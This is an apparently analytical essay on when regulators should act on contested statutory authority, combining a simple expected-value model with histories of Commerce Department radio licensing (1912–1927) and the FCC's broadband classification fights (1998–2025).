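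Brito and Cortez are both persuasive, and their case is stronger because courts generally review only final agency action, which means companies usually can't challenge a speech or warning letter. So if an agency's main problem is a disputed word in a statute, issuing a threat delays the ruling that would settle what the word means.

### A model of the choice

A simple model of this tradeoff compares an agency that issues a rule now with one that waits for a ruling in someone else's lawsuit and writes the same rule if the court agrees with the agency's reading of the law.

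- N is the rule's net benefit per year in force, after subtracting the yearly cost of complying with it.
- p is the chance that the courts uphold the agency's reading.
- A is the number of years until an appellate ruling if the agency acts.
- W is the number of years until an appellate ruling if the agency waits.
- M is the number of further years that a waiting agency needs to write its rule.
- S is the unwinding cost, meaning what people lose when a court strikes down a rule they have complied with.

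Suppose the agency acts. The rule is in force for A years before the ruling, whichever way the ruling goes, and produces benefits of A·N. If the court upholds the reading, the rule simply continues. A waiting agency would not have had its rule in place until year W+M, so acting early has gained another W+M−A years of benefits. If the court rejects the reading, people lose S. After year W+M the two agencies are in the same position, because both have the rule or neither does. As long as W+M is greater than A, the expected advantage of acting over waiting is therefore:

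A·N + p(W + M − A)N − (1 − p)S

Suppose, with invented numbers and money in millions of dollars, that N is 100, A is 2, W is 4, M is 1.5 and S is 500. The rule produces 200 in benefits before the ruling. Winning in court adds 3.5 years of benefits, worth 350, and losing costs 500.

If p is 0.4, acting is worth 200 + 140 − 300, or 40 more than waiting. If p is 0.2, it is worth 200 + 70 − 400, which is 130 less than waiting. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even chance:

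p = (S − A·N) / (S + (W + M − A)N) = 300/850, or about 0.35

So an agency can be right to act on a reading of the law that courts will probably reject. Here, a one-in-three chance of being upheld is nearly enough to justify acting, because the rule provides two years of benefits before any court can strike it down.

If S is smaller than A·N, the formula ranks acting above waiting even when p is zero. An agency could then come out ahead by issuing a rule it knows to be unlawful and collecting the benefits until a court stops it. The model has no term for legitimacy or for the displacement of Congress, and those omissions matter most in this uncomfortable case. It also adds up gains and losses regardless of who bears them. The public might receive most of N while a handful of companies bear S.

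Preparation can make waiting less harmful. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing advanced AI, warns that governments take a long time to build the capacity to regulate well, so those that wait for uncertainty to clear may have too little time to prepare. In the model, that capacity affects M. If the agency drafts its rule during the lawsuit and cuts M from 1.5 years to six months, the advantage of acting early at p = 0.4 falls from 40 to zero.

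### Stays, harmful rules and missing lawsuits

If a judge stays the rule at once, it produces no benefits before the ruling, and A·N drops out of the formula. Acting early can still be better than waiting, because a stay also spares companies from spending money on a rule that may not survive. Suppose it cuts the unwinding cost from 500 to 100. At p = 0.4, the advantage of acting is then 140 − 60 = 80, twice what it was without the stay. If companies have already spent the full 500 when the judge intervenes, acting is 160 worse than waiting. Judges are also more likely to stay a rule they expect to strike down, so a stay should make the agency less confident that the rule will survive. If p is 0.2 and the unwinding cost is 100, acting is 10 worse than waiting.

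N may be negative, because some rules do more harm than good. If N is −100 and the other numbers stay the same, acting is the worse choice at every value of p. More often, an agency doesn't know whether its rule will help, which makes the choice harder. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the value of the information that a decision-maker gains by putting off an irreversible commitment. The OECD traces the concept to 1974 papers by Arrow and Fisher and by Henry. Quasi-option value exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is hard to undo and the decision-maker can learn something by waiting.

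Livermore (2013) applies the related idea of real options to offshore oil. Officials often treat a decision to drill as now or never, and so ignore the value of waiting to learn more about prices, extraction costs and environmental damage. That value can be large when these are very uncertain. The White House's 2003 instructions to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, known as Circular A-4, also state that delay can have an option value. According to Dudley, of George Washington University, the government replaced them in November 2023 and reinstated them in February 2025.

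To see the effect in the model, suppose N is equally likely to be +300 or −100, and the agency will learn which only in year 5.5. The average is still 100, so at p = 0.4 the formula still gives acting an advantage of 40. But if N turns out to be −100, an agency that waited can drop the rule, while one that acted and won in court has to repeal a rule that companies have already complied with, which again costs 500. The chance of this is 20%, so the expected loss is 100, which makes acting 60 worse than waiting.

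An agency can recover some of this value by making its early rule easier to undo. Lee (2013), in *An Options Approach to Agency Rulemaking*, proposes that an agency facing strong opposition and poor data should commit in advance to repeal the rule or grant exemptions if certain things happen. Lee argues that this raises the rule's expected net benefit and that courts should require less proof at the outset in return. In the last example, if such a commitment halved the unwinding cost to 250, acting would be 140 better than waiting. But judges don't have to accept less proof, and the proposal addresses uncertainty about facts, so it doesn't help an agency if Congress withheld the power to make the rule.

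In some disputes no court will rule unless the agency acts, because nobody else has a reason to sue. W then has no limit. Over a ten-year period, a waiting agency would have no rule at all, so an agency that acts and wins gains eight extra years of benefits. At p = 0.4, the advantage of acting rises from 40 to 220, and the break-even chance falls from about 0.35 to 0.23. The realistic alternative to acting now in these disputes is acting later, and delay is worthwhile only if the agency uses the time to learn something or improve its case.

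### How often agencies win

An agency's lawyers have to estimate p for their own reading, but past cases offer a starting point. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (Barnett and Walker, 2017), the standard study from before *Loper Bright*, examined 1,558 agency interpretations that federal appeals courts reviewed between 2003 and 2013 in decisions citing *Chevron*. The courts upheld 71% of them, and the rate was almost 25 percentage points higher when judges applied *Chevron* deference than when they did not.

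In *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, Goodwin and Holm (2026) examined 91 cases from the first 14 months after judges no longer had to defer to agencies. The courts agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%. The rate depended heavily on how the court approached the statute.

| How the court resolved the question | Cases | Agency's reading upheld | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier *Chevron* decision already settled it | 5 | 5 | 100% |
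| The statute's words were unambiguous | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had given the agency discretion | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The words were ambiguous and the judge chose the best reading | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

In the worked example, acting is 168 better than waiting if the agency has a 55% chance of winning in court, and about 121 worse if the chance is 21%. An agency would therefore like to know in advance which approach the court will take. It can check whether Congress gave it the power to define the term, but it can't be sure that a judge will find a word ambiguous. Judges often explain an agency's loss by calling the words "unambiguous", so the 21% partly reflects how they describe losses after deciding the case, which makes it less useful for predicting them.

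The same cases offer some evidence on whether an agency earns respect in court by publishing a careful interpretation early. Judges considered the *Skidmore* factors in 15 of the 49 cases where they chose the best reading of ambiguous words. Agencies won eight of the 15, or 53%, about the same rate as in the whole group. A few judges used the factors against the agency. Fifteen cases are too few to prove much, but they give an agency little reason to rush out an interpretation in the hope of deference.

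Goodwin and Holm wrote for the Center for Progressive Reform, which favours stronger regulation, but their result itself has not been contentious. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group on the other side, accepts the fall from about 70% to 57% in *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026) and treats it as evidence that *Loper Bright* is working as intended. In January 2026, a Justice Department attorney said that appeals courts had mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*, 2026).

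New rules have done much worse than that. Craig studied 111 appeals court decisions that cited *Loper Bright* and 121 trial court decisions that discussed it seriously, all from the first six months after the ruling. Judges struck down new agency rules almost 84% of the time, but upheld other agency actions, such as orders, more than 60% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the difference. Craig thinks many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway, and several courts reviewed the same Education Department rule on sex discrimination, so the total may count some disputes more than once. Without any adjustment for these problems, the figures would make a new rule a bad bet in the worked example and an individual order a good one.

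These rates cover only the actions that somebody challenged. *Analyzing Major Rules in the Courts*, by Dimenstein, Goodson and Szeto, examined all 1,870 major rules that agencies issued between 1996 and the end of the first Trump administration, and found that most never ended up in court. That is reassuring for an agency with an ordinary rule, but less so for one whose legal premise is already in dispute, because companies that object loudly to an agency's reading of the law are the most likely to sue over it.

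### Whether the rule helps

Evidence on N is harder to find, and some of the best comes from medical devices, where researchers can compare stricter and looser rules. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the United States with the European Union, which required less testing before sale. They found that doctors and patients learned valuable things about the devices from the stricter American tests, and that American policy was close to the best balance between learning and delay. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied cases where the FDA relaxed its device rules. Afterward, more companies entered the market, more and better devices appeared, and procedures became cheaper. Severe injuries and malfunctions did not increase, and for mature technologies they fell, perhaps because standards and the fear of lawsuits replaced review before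 sale.

These findings are compatible, because testing may be worth more for a new kind of device than for a familiar one. But they mean an agency can't assume N is positive just because its rule has a worthy purpose.

Regulatory uncertainty can delay new products and make them more expensive to bring to market. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) compared how long the FDA took to approve the first device in a new category with how long it took to approve later ones. The first company waited 34% longer, or 7.2 months, which implies about 28 months instead of 21. By Stern's rough calculation, a delay of that length adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Earlier studies of drugs had instead found regulatory advantages for the company that went first. Small companies were less likely to be pioneers in new device markets, which fits the idea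 that they can least afford the wait.

Stern found that technical novelty did little to explain why the first device takes longer to approve. Approval times fell once the FDA published objective guidelines on what it expected. Smith School of Business' *Counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation* reports a drop of about 40%, or 6.1 months, for nine kinds of device that received such guidance. *How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process*, a study of nanomedicine around the time of an FDA report in 2007, likewise found that uncertainty slowed the move from research to practical applications, especially on emerging topics.

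The device results suggest that AI regulators can get some of the benefit of acting early by issuing clear guidance, with little disruption if it later has to be undone. The comparison is imperfect because nobody doubted the FDA's authority over these devices, and guidance can't settle whether a statute applies. The FDA may also have written guidelines for devices its reviewers already understood well, in which case approvals would have sped up somewhat anyway.

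## Radio and the US Commerce Department, 1912 to 1927

The US Commerce Department's authority over radio broadcasting was doubtful from the start, unlike the FDA's authority over medical devices. The department still regulated American broadcasting for about five years before a trial judge and the government's lawyers stopped it.

### A law for ships and telegraphs

When the U.S. Congress passed the Radio Act in August 1912, radio mostly carried telegraph messages, many of them to and from ships. The Act carried out international treaties on interference. It required private stations to get a licence from the commerce secretary, and anyone who operated without one risked a $500 fine and the loss of their equipment.

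Congress wrote most of the operating rules into the Act. A station could choose any normal wavelength outside the range of 600 to 1,600 metres. Private stations that did no commercial business had to stay at or below 200 metres unless the secretary gave special permission. The only rule on sharing time protected naval and military stations. Another clause required each licence to state the station's wavelength "for the prevention of interference" and its hours of work, but left unclear whether the secretary could choose the wavelength and hours.

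Extending the Act to broadcasting was fairly easy, because its wording covered any apparatus for radio communication. The legal dispute was over whether the secretary could ration the airwaves by refusing licences or deciding who could broadcast when.

### Five years of allocation

Regular broadcasting began in Pittsburgh in November 1920, and by the end of 1922 there were 576 stations (Hazlett, 1990, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*). The Commerce Department initially put broadcasters on a single wavelength, 360 metres, and left them to take turns, so it caused some of the early interference itself. When that wavelength filled up, Herbert Hoover, the commerce secretary, began refusing licences.

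Intercity Radio, the telegraph company that challenged Hoover in court, had sent messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. Its licence expired in November 1921, and Hoover refused to renew it, saying he couldn't find a wavelength for the company, according to Bethel University's summary of the case. In *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923), the Court of Appeals of the District of Columbia upheld an order to issue the licence. The court held that Hoover had to license anyone who met the statutory requirements, although he could still choose wavelengths and hours that kept interference low. The case went on to the Supreme Court, which never decided it.

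Hoover made full use of his remaining power. In 1923 the department spread broadcasters over about 70 channels and gave the clearest ones to large companies such as AT&T and RCA. When the channels filled up too, the department made stations share time, then answered new applications slowly, and eventually stopped granting them, in defiance of *Intercity*.

The system depended on the stations' consent. Hoover held a radio conference every year from 1922 to 1925, and in 1925 the delegates promised to support him even if he departed from their recommendations. Established stations had good reason to cooperate because the freeze kept competitors out. A newcomer had to buy an existing station, and the department then recognised the buyer as the licensee. The *Chicago Tribune* bought a station for $50,000 in 1924. When the Chicago Federation of Labor applied for a free licence instead, the department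 replied in January 1926 that no wavelengths were available. Morris Ernst of the American Civil Liberties Union told Congress that year that buying a station would have cost the federation $250,000.

Hoover had requested legislation since the early 1920s and never treated the voluntary system as a substitute for it. Three bills passed one house of Congress but did not become law. Hoover later blamed the voluntary system's success, because committee members kept telling him, "it is working well, so why bother?" This is the clearest evidence from the period that an agency can delay new legislation by making do with an inadequate law.

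### How the department lost control

E. F. McDonald of the Zenith Radio Corporation sat on a committee at the Commerce Department's *Fourth National Radio Conference* in November 1925. The licence for Zenith's station near Chicago let it broadcast only on Thursdays from 10 p.m. to midnight, and only if General Electric didn't want the time for its Denver station. In December Zenith went on air outside those hours, on one of six wavelengths reserved for Canada. Hoover had said he would welcome a test case, and the government prosecuted Zenith and McDonald.

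On 16 April 1926, in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, Judge Wilkerson of the federal trial court in Chicago found for the defendants. He reasoned that Congress had given the secretary no express power to make regulations. The clause about hours appeared to refer to the rule that protected naval stations, and a court could not extend any ambiguous wording in it to create a crime. If Congress had meant to let the secretary divide time between Zenith and General Electric, the Act would raise constitutional doubts because it gave him no standard for doing so. The Act also had a specific rule on wavelengths with its own $100 penalty, so the government could not prosecute Zenith over its wavelength under the harsher general provision.

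The department could not rely on its established practice. Wilkerson wrote that "administrative rulings cannot add to the terms of an act of Congress" or criminalize conduct that Congress had not.

Wilkerson's decision bound no other court and conflicted with part of *Intercity*. The Commerce Department asked the Justice Department to clarify Commerce's authority over radio. *A request for decision on radio law* (1926), an item in an electrical engineering journal, described the right to assign wavelengths as "the key to the whole regulation". On 8 July 1926 William Donovan, the acting attorney general, concluded that Hoover could not assign channels, fix hours, limit power or issue licences for a limited period. Hoover still had to license every qualified applicant.

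The opinion that ended the department's control came from inside the government. The only appellate ruling on the Act had allowed Hoover more authority than that opinion did.

### What stations did next

Stations soon began changing frequencies, and new stations started broadcasting. The best figures come from the Federal Radio Commission (1927), which took over the following spring, although it had an interest in making the earlier period look disorderly.

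- It found 732 stations on 89 wavelengths. About 250 of them were new.
- Because they knew the Commerce Department couldn't stop them, 129 stations were using wavelengths between the regular ones. Each typically disturbed the channels above and below it as well as its own.
- Another 41 were on or overlapping the six Canadian wavelengths, despite personal appeals from members of the president's cabinet.
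- Some older stations had increased their power five to ten times.
- Stations in the same city needed about 50 kilocycles between them, but some were only 2 to 20 apart.

One commissioner compared the whistling on a receiver to a peanut roaster.

Hoover did little to stop any of this. Nearly all the broadcasters urged him to arrange a voluntary truce, but he refused, and there was no radio conference in 1926. Hazlett concludes that Hoover let the confusion grow to put pressure on Congress, citing his failure to appeal *Zenith* among other evidence. That failure is weaker evidence than it seems, because *Zenith* was a criminal case that ended in a finding for the defendants, and the government generally can't appeal an acquittal. But Hoover could have looked for another test case, and his refusal to broker a truce is harder to explain.

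### Did early action work?

Hoover's decision to regulate radio on weak legal authority can look like a success. Radio grew quickly, and most stations kept to their wavelengths. When the arrangement collapsed, Congress passed a law within months, after years of failing to do so. Officials in the department's radio division reportedly welcomed the *Zenith* decision because they expected it to force Congress to act.

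The breakdown probably affected when the law passed more than whether it passed. Senators were already holding hearings on radio control in January 1926, three months before *Zenith*. Hoover's order also harmed groups he had no legal right to turn away, such as the Chicago Federation of Labor.

The economist Ronald Coase raised a deeper objection in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959). In 1943 the Supreme Court had explained the history of radio regulation by pointing out that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one. Coase replied that almost every resource is scarce, and he thought Congress had misunderstood the problem. There would also be chaos if one person grew wheat on a field while another used it as a car park. Society avoids this by giving someone an exclusive right to the land and letting people buy and sell it, and Coase wanted the same for frequencies.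 He thought the aim should be to get the most value out of the airwaves, which may mean tolerating some interference (Essential Scholars, 2023).

Hazlett agrees with Coase about property rights but thinks Congress understood them. People were already trading frequencies. When AT&T sold its New York station WEAF to RCA for $1 million in September 1926, $800,000 of the price was for the channel. A court in Chicago had also begun to recognise ownership of frequencies.

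That case was *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*. The *Tribune*'s station, WGN, had used a wavelength of 302.8 metres since December 1925 and had an audience of more than 500,000, according to Moultry's *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station, Inc.* In September 1926 a rival moved to a frequency 40 kilocycles from WGN's. The *Tribune* sued in an Illinois state court, arguing that nearby stations needed 50 kilocycles of separation. The rival answered that 40 was enough and that any remaining static came from listeners' poor receivers. It also argued that the 1912 Act left state courts no authority over radio.

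In November Judge Francis Wilson sided with the *Tribune*. No precedent dealt with radio, so he borrowed from other areas of law. A business can acquire rights in a name by building up goodwill under it, and people can acquire rights to river water by using it. Wilson reasoned that WGN had spent money and taught the public where to find it on the dial, so "priority of time creates a superiority in right". He ordered the rival to stay at least 50 kilocycles away until a final hearing. Other stations quickly filed similar suits.

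Congress also moved quickly, passing a joint resolution on 8 December that limited the length of licences and made applicants waive any claim to own a wavelength. The Radio Act of 1927, which became law on 23 February, kept the waiver and created a five-member commission to license stations according to "public interest, convenience, or necessity". Hazlett sees a bargain in which large broadcasters got protection from new competitors and politicians got influence over a powerful medium. In one of its first decisions, the commission refused to widen the broadcast band. Widening it would have made room for more stations, and the large broadcasters had opposed it since 1925.

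### The historians' replies

Historians mostly accept that Congress knew about property rights in frequencies, but they disagree about why it rejected them. Moss and Fein (2003), in *Radio Regulation Revisited*, argue that lawmakers feared concentrated political power. Anyone could start another newspaper, but a company that bought a city's few frequencies could decide which candidates its residents heard. They compare a market in frequencies to a market in votes, which would be efficient in an economist's sense but unacceptable in a democracy. They also point out that the 1927 Act barred foreigners from holding licences. Existing broadcasters gained nothing from that rule, since it reduced the number of potential buyers for their stations.

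The importance of *Oak Leaves* is also disputed. Moss and Fein cite Charlotte Twight, who argues that the ruling can't have been pivotal because Congress had begun moving towards legislation months earlier. The January 1926 hearings support her argument, since senators were already discussing a bill to make stations disclaim ownership of the airwaves. Hugh Aitken is more sympathetic to Hazlett. He concedes that Hazlett attributes a lot to a single state court decision, but notes that the ruling was widely discussed and could have shaped the industry if other courts had followed it.

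State courts probably could not have resolved radio interference on their own. *Oak Leaves* was a preliminary order in a dispute between neighbours, and radio interference crosses state lines. According to the engineering evidence in *United States v. American Bond & Mortgage Co* (1929), a 5,000-watt station could at times spoil its channel across the country, and even a 50-watt station would almost certainly cause interference outside its own state. A station in Illinois might have had to sue in a dozen states whose judges disagreed about priority.

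Wilson's reasoning also relied on Hoover's work. Wilson cited broadcasters' customs about wavelengths and hours, and WGN could build an audience at 302.8 metres partly because the department had kept other stations away. If the courts had gone on to create property rights, they would largely have confirmed an allocation that Hoover had made without legal authority. The effects of early regulation can outlast a defeat in court, because people rely on it when they invest and then ask judges to protect their investment.

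### The gap and who paid for it

The country went seven and a half months without effective regulation between Donovan's opinion and the new Act, and the interference lasted longer. The Act's penalties took effect only on 24 April 1927, when the commission moved the 129 stations back to regular wavelengths and cleared the Canadian channels. A new national allocation took effect on 15 June, more than eleven months after the opinion. The commission issued licences for only 60 days at a time so that it could correct mistakes in its early decisions.

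Listeners suffered much of the harm and had nobody to sue. Established stations lost part of their audience, and Canadians lost clear reception on channels that an agreement had promised them. The gap in regulation did, however, give the 250 new stations an opportunity.

Small stations bore much of the later burden. The commission initially found room for all 732 stations, which doesn't fit well with Hazlett's claim that it immediately removed marginal competitors. But the commission also said that interference would continue unless at least 400 closed. Educational stations fell from 98 in 1927 to 43 in 1933. The company in *American Bond* had broadcast since 1924 and built a new transmitter in 1927 with the commission's permission, but it lost its licence a year later.

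The new Act gave the commission the two things Wilkerson had found missing in 1926, an express power to assign wavelengths and a standard for using it. Congress kept the same scheme in the Communications Act of 1934, which the FCC still administers. Wilkerson also heard *American Bond*, and he wrote that if people were to enjoy radio at all, "it must be subjected to national regulation". He had objected to Hoover's lack of authority, which Congress could fix. It did so within months because members had been drafting radio bills since 1921 and both houses had versions ready to combine. If an agency loses in court when no such bill exists, the gap in its authority could last much longer.

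## Broadband and the FCC, 1998 to 2025

Congress repaired the radio law within months of its collapse, but it has never said how the law should classify broadband. The FCC has reversed its own classification three times. The courts accepted the first two reversals, but an appeals court rejected the third in January 2025. The FCC probably can't change the classification again by itself.

### Two kinds of service

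The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which amended the Communications Act of 1934, distinguishes telecommunications services from information services. "Telecommunications" means carrying information of the user's choice between points the user chooses, "without change in the form or content". A company that offers this to the public for a fee provides a telecommunications service. An information service is "the offering of a capability" for storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. An ordinary phone call is a telecommunications service, and a website such as Netflix is an information service.

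Broadband service has features of both a telecommunications service and an information service. A provider carries data between its customers and websites, which looks like telecommunications. But it also runs a directory, the domain name system, that turns web addresses into the numerical ones computers use, and it caches popular pages, storing copies near its customers so that the pages load faster.

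The classification matters because a company that provides a telecommunications service is a common carrier under Title II of the Act, which Congress wrote with telephone monopolies in mind. A common carrier must charge reasonable prices without discriminating between customers, connect its network to other carriers' networks and pay into a "universal service" fund. The FCC must waive these duties where the public interest requires it. The FCC can't treat an information service as a common carrier, and has only limited powers over such services. Most of the dispute has been about net neutrality, the principle that a broadband provider should not block or slow lawful content, or favour websites that pay it.

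The categories "information service" and "telecommunications service" descend from rules the FCC made in 1980 for data-processing services that ran over telephone lines. In the late 1990s, one company usually still ran the line and another provided Internet access over it, and more than 90% of connected households dialled in by phone. The Sixth Circuit's *In re* (2025), the ruling that ended the dispute, describes two decisions the FCC made in 1998. The FCC told Congress that Internet access was an information service. It also classified DSL, a faster way of sending data over phone lines, as a telecommunications service, because a phone company using it only carried data to somebody else's Internet service. Neither decision addressed cable companies that both owned the line and provided Internet access.

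### A court goes first

That question reached a court through a merger. AT&T was buying TCI, a large cable company, and needed local governments to approve the transfer of TCI's franchises. In December 1998 Portland, Oregon, and the surrounding county agreed, on condition that AT&T open its cable lines to rival Internet providers. AT&T refused and sued.

The FCC approved the merger without an open-access condition. It could also have settled which legal category cable broadband belonged to, but it declined to do so, both as a regulator and as a friend of the court. In *AT&T Corp. v. City of Portland*, Thomas (2000), writing for the Ninth Circuit, pointed out that the judges therefore had no agency interpretation to defer to.

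The court rejected Portland's claim that AT&T's broadband product was a "cable service", which the Act limits to one-way programming with a little interaction. It split the product into a "pipeline" and the Internet service carried over it. The pipeline was a telecommunications service, and the Act bars cities from using cable franchises to regulate those. So AT&T won, but on reasoning that made it a common carrier. Although rival Internet providers lost the open-access condition Portland had imposed, they could now use that reasoning to argue for open access everywhere.

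Other courts reached conflicting results in 1999 and 2000, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2003) recounts. The FCC opened a proceeding in September 2000, and in March 2002 it disagreed with the Ninth Circuit, concluding that cable companies sold a single integrated product that was only an information service. Opponents challenged the decision in several courts, and a lottery sent the case to the Ninth Circuit. In October 2003 that court struck down the disputed part. The judges did not ask whether the FCC's reading was reasonable, because they thought *Portland* had already decided the question.

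The Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit in June 2005, by six votes to three, in *Brand X*. The justices disagreed about the meaning of "offering". In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the majority compared a cable company to a car dealer, who "offers" cars but would not normally be said to offer engines. The dissenters compared it to a restaurant that delivers pizza, which plainly offers both pizza and delivery. The majority took this disagreement as proof that the word was ambiguous, which left the choice of meaning to the FCC. It added that whether the parts of a product are integrated depends on how the technology works, which the agency should judge first.

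The majority also held that *Portland* did not bind the FCC, because the court in that case had found the best reading of the statute, not the only permissible one. If the earlier ruling did bind the FCC, an agency's authority would depend on whether it or a court happened to rule first, which the majority thought made no sense. The FCC therefore lost no legal authority by holding back in 2000, though the industry went five years without a settled answer. Now that *Loper Bright* has ended the *Brand X* rule, an agency that waits could lose the chance to choose the category.

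### Net neutrality without Title II

The FCC extended its 2002 reading to DSL in 2005, to broadband over power lines in 2006 and to wireless broadband in 2007. It then spent several years trying to impose net neutrality on companies it had placed in the lightly regulated category.

The FCC began with voluntary guidelines in 2005, according to Mondaq's *Why the FCC's Net Neutrality Rules Were Struck Down*, and tried to enforce them in 2008 against Comcast, which opponents accused of secretly degrading its customers' file-sharing traffic. The FCC admitted it had no express power over how providers managed their networks. It relied instead on a general clause that lets it do what is necessary to carry out its functions. In April 2010 the D.C. Circuit set the order against Comcast aside because the FCC had not tied it to any actual grant of authority.

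In December 2010 the FCC tried again, adopting formal rules against blocking and unreasonable discrimination without changing broadband's classification. The D.C. Circuit struck these rules down in January 2014 because they created common-carrier duties, which the FCC could impose only under Title II.

The FCC's attempt to keep broadband in one legal category while imposing the duties of the other thus took more than five years and failed twice. It left the agency defending rules that its own reading of the statute undermined, though it may have looked cautious because reclassifying broadband was bound to provoke a bigger fight.

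### Two reversals, both lawful

In February 2015 the FCC reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service, waived many of the Title II duties, and used the new classification to adopt net neutrality rules. The D.C. Circuit upheld the order in June 2016. Under *Chevron*, the court only had to find the FCC's reading of the statute reasonable. Judge Stephen Williams dissented in part. He accepted that the FCC had authority to reclassify broadband, but thought its decision was arbitrary because it had not found that broadband providers held market power (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2016).

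After a change of president, the FCC voted in December 2017 to classify broadband as an information service again and to repeal the rules. The vote came 18 months after the D.C. Circuit's ruling and before the Supreme Court had decided whether to hear the case. The Court declined to hear it in 2018.

The D.C. Circuit also upheld the repeal, in *Mozilla v. FCC* (October 2019; edited text in Minor and Speta, 2020, *Internet and Telecommunication Regulation*). The FCC had relied on the directory and caching functions to show that providers do more than carry data. Opponents replied that these functions were too minor a part of the service to determine its classification. The court answered that the Supreme Court had never required information processing to make up any particular share of the product. When opponents cited the 2016 ruling, the court said it had found the 2015 reading permissible,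 not mandatory.

The court did find fault with the FCC's reasoning on three narrower points: public safety, access to utility poles, and the Lifeline subsidy for low-income customers. It sent these back to the FCC for further work but left the repeal in place.

### Why the FCC could not stop the states

The D.C. Circuit did vacate one part of the repeal, a directive barring states from adopting any rule that the FCC had repealed or decided not to impose, or any rule stricter than the FCC's order. The court ruled that the FCC had shown no legal authority for the directive.

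An agency can displace state law only with power that Congress has given it. In repealing its net neutrality rules, the FCC had concluded that Title II did not apply to broadband, so it could not use Title II to displace state broadband laws. A federal policy of leaving an industry alone does not give the agency the power to do so. *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?*, from Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that supports net neutrality, calls this ironic and makes the same argument about the FCC's interest in preempting state AI laws.

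The FCC could still make the narrower argument that federal law preempted a particular state law because the two conflicted. Arnold & Porter's *FCC Internet Deregulation Survives Court Challenge* (2019) quotes the court's objection that the directive went "far beyond conflict preemption". As an analysis on JD Supra explains, the judges could not determine in advance that every possible state rule would conflict with federal law.

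Judge Williams dissented here as well. He argued that states could now reimpose everything the FCC had removed and leave its order "meaningless", according to *Administrative Law Recent Case*, a Harvard Law Review comment. Some precedent supported him. The Eighth Circuit had held in 2007 and 2018 that state regulation of an information service conflicts with the federal policy of non-regulation, according to the Federalist Society's *The Preemption Predicament Over Broadband Internet Access Services*.

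Williams was probably right about the practical effect, since California, Washington and New York have all adopted their own net neutrality measures. But his objection is that the result is bad for the FCC's policy, and that does not give the agency legal authority. An agency that wants a single national policy of light regulation needs either a law from Congress or a reading of its statute that leaves it some power over the service.

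### The third reversal

In April 2024, under another president, the FCC again reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service and restored most of the 2015 approach. Two months later the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright*. Broadband companies had filed challenges in eight circuits, and this time the lottery sent them to the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. That court refused to transfer the case to the D.C. Circuit.

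On 1 August three Sixth Circuit judges stayed the order before it took effect. Their decision, *In re* (2024), relied on the major questions doctrine. Congress had told the FCC to decide whether certain satellite services were common carriers, but had never given it that task for broadband. The companies also faced delays to new products and compliance costs they could not recover. The FCC objected that the companies had not estimated those costs, and the judges replied that the FCC itself had expected some increase in its order. They also would not weigh the costs against the benefits of a rule they thought unlawful, so an agency can't count on a rule's benefits to prevent a stay.

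A different panel set the order aside on 2 January 2025 without using the major questions doctrine. It read the statute for itself and gave most weight to the words "offering of a capability". On its reading, a provider need not process or retrieve anything itself, so long as it gives customers the ability to do so. Broadband met that test because it lets people retrieve videos from Netflix and posts from Facebook.

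The FCC reasonably objected that a telephone also lets people obtain information from others, so the court's reading seemed to turn phone service, the clearest case of telecommunications, into an information service. The judges answered that "information" in this definition means something like stored data, whereas a telephone company only transmits what the speaker creates during the call. The distinction works for conversation but fits voicemail and recorded menus less well, and the court treated those as separate services added to the call.

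*Brand X* did not settle the case for either side. *Loper Bright* had preserved earlier rulings that "specific agency actions" were lawful, but the court reasoned that the action approved in *Brand X* in 2005 was the FCC's 2002 decision, not its 2024 order.

The Sixth Circuit also treated the FCC's position in the years after 1996 as useful evidence of what the statute meant, so the view the FCC announced in 1998 helped defeat the one it held in 2024. The early record was less uniform than the court suggested. Common-carrier rules applied to the transmission part of DSL until 2005, as the *Mozilla* opinion notes. The court discounted this on the ground that DSL was then only a means of transmission, which is a fair but incomplete answer.

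Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What's Next for Broadband Oversight?* criticizes the court for grouping broadband, which relies on wires and poles, with Etsy and Reddit instead of with the phone company. But the full court refused to rehear the case in March 2025, and that August the public interest groups decided not to go to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *In re*.

| FCC decision | How it treated broadband | First appellate ruling | Result | Months from FCC vote to ruling |
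|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002, cable broadband | Information service | October 2003 | Struck down in part; the Supreme Court reversed in June 2005 | 19 (39 to the Supreme Court) |
| August 2008, order against Comcast | Information service | April 2010 | Struck down | 20 |
| December 2010, first net neutrality rules | Information service | January 2014 | Main rules struck down | 37 |
| February 2015, reclassification | Telecommunications service | June 2016 | Upheld | 16 |
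| December 2017, repeal | Information service | October 2019 | Mostly upheld | 22 |
| April 2024, second reclassification | Telecommunications service | January 2025 | Struck down | 8 |

### Did the rules do any good or harm?

Despite this litigation, there is little strong evidence of what the rules did. When the FCC repealed them, it relied on studies that compared broadband companies' investment before and after the 2015 order, and concluded that common-carrier status had probably reduced investment. Opponents criticised particular studies and said the FCC had ignored contrary data. The D.C. Circuit accepted the FCC's conclusion largely because the agency had repeatedly admitted weaknesses in the studies and claimed only that "the balance of the evidence" favoured its view.

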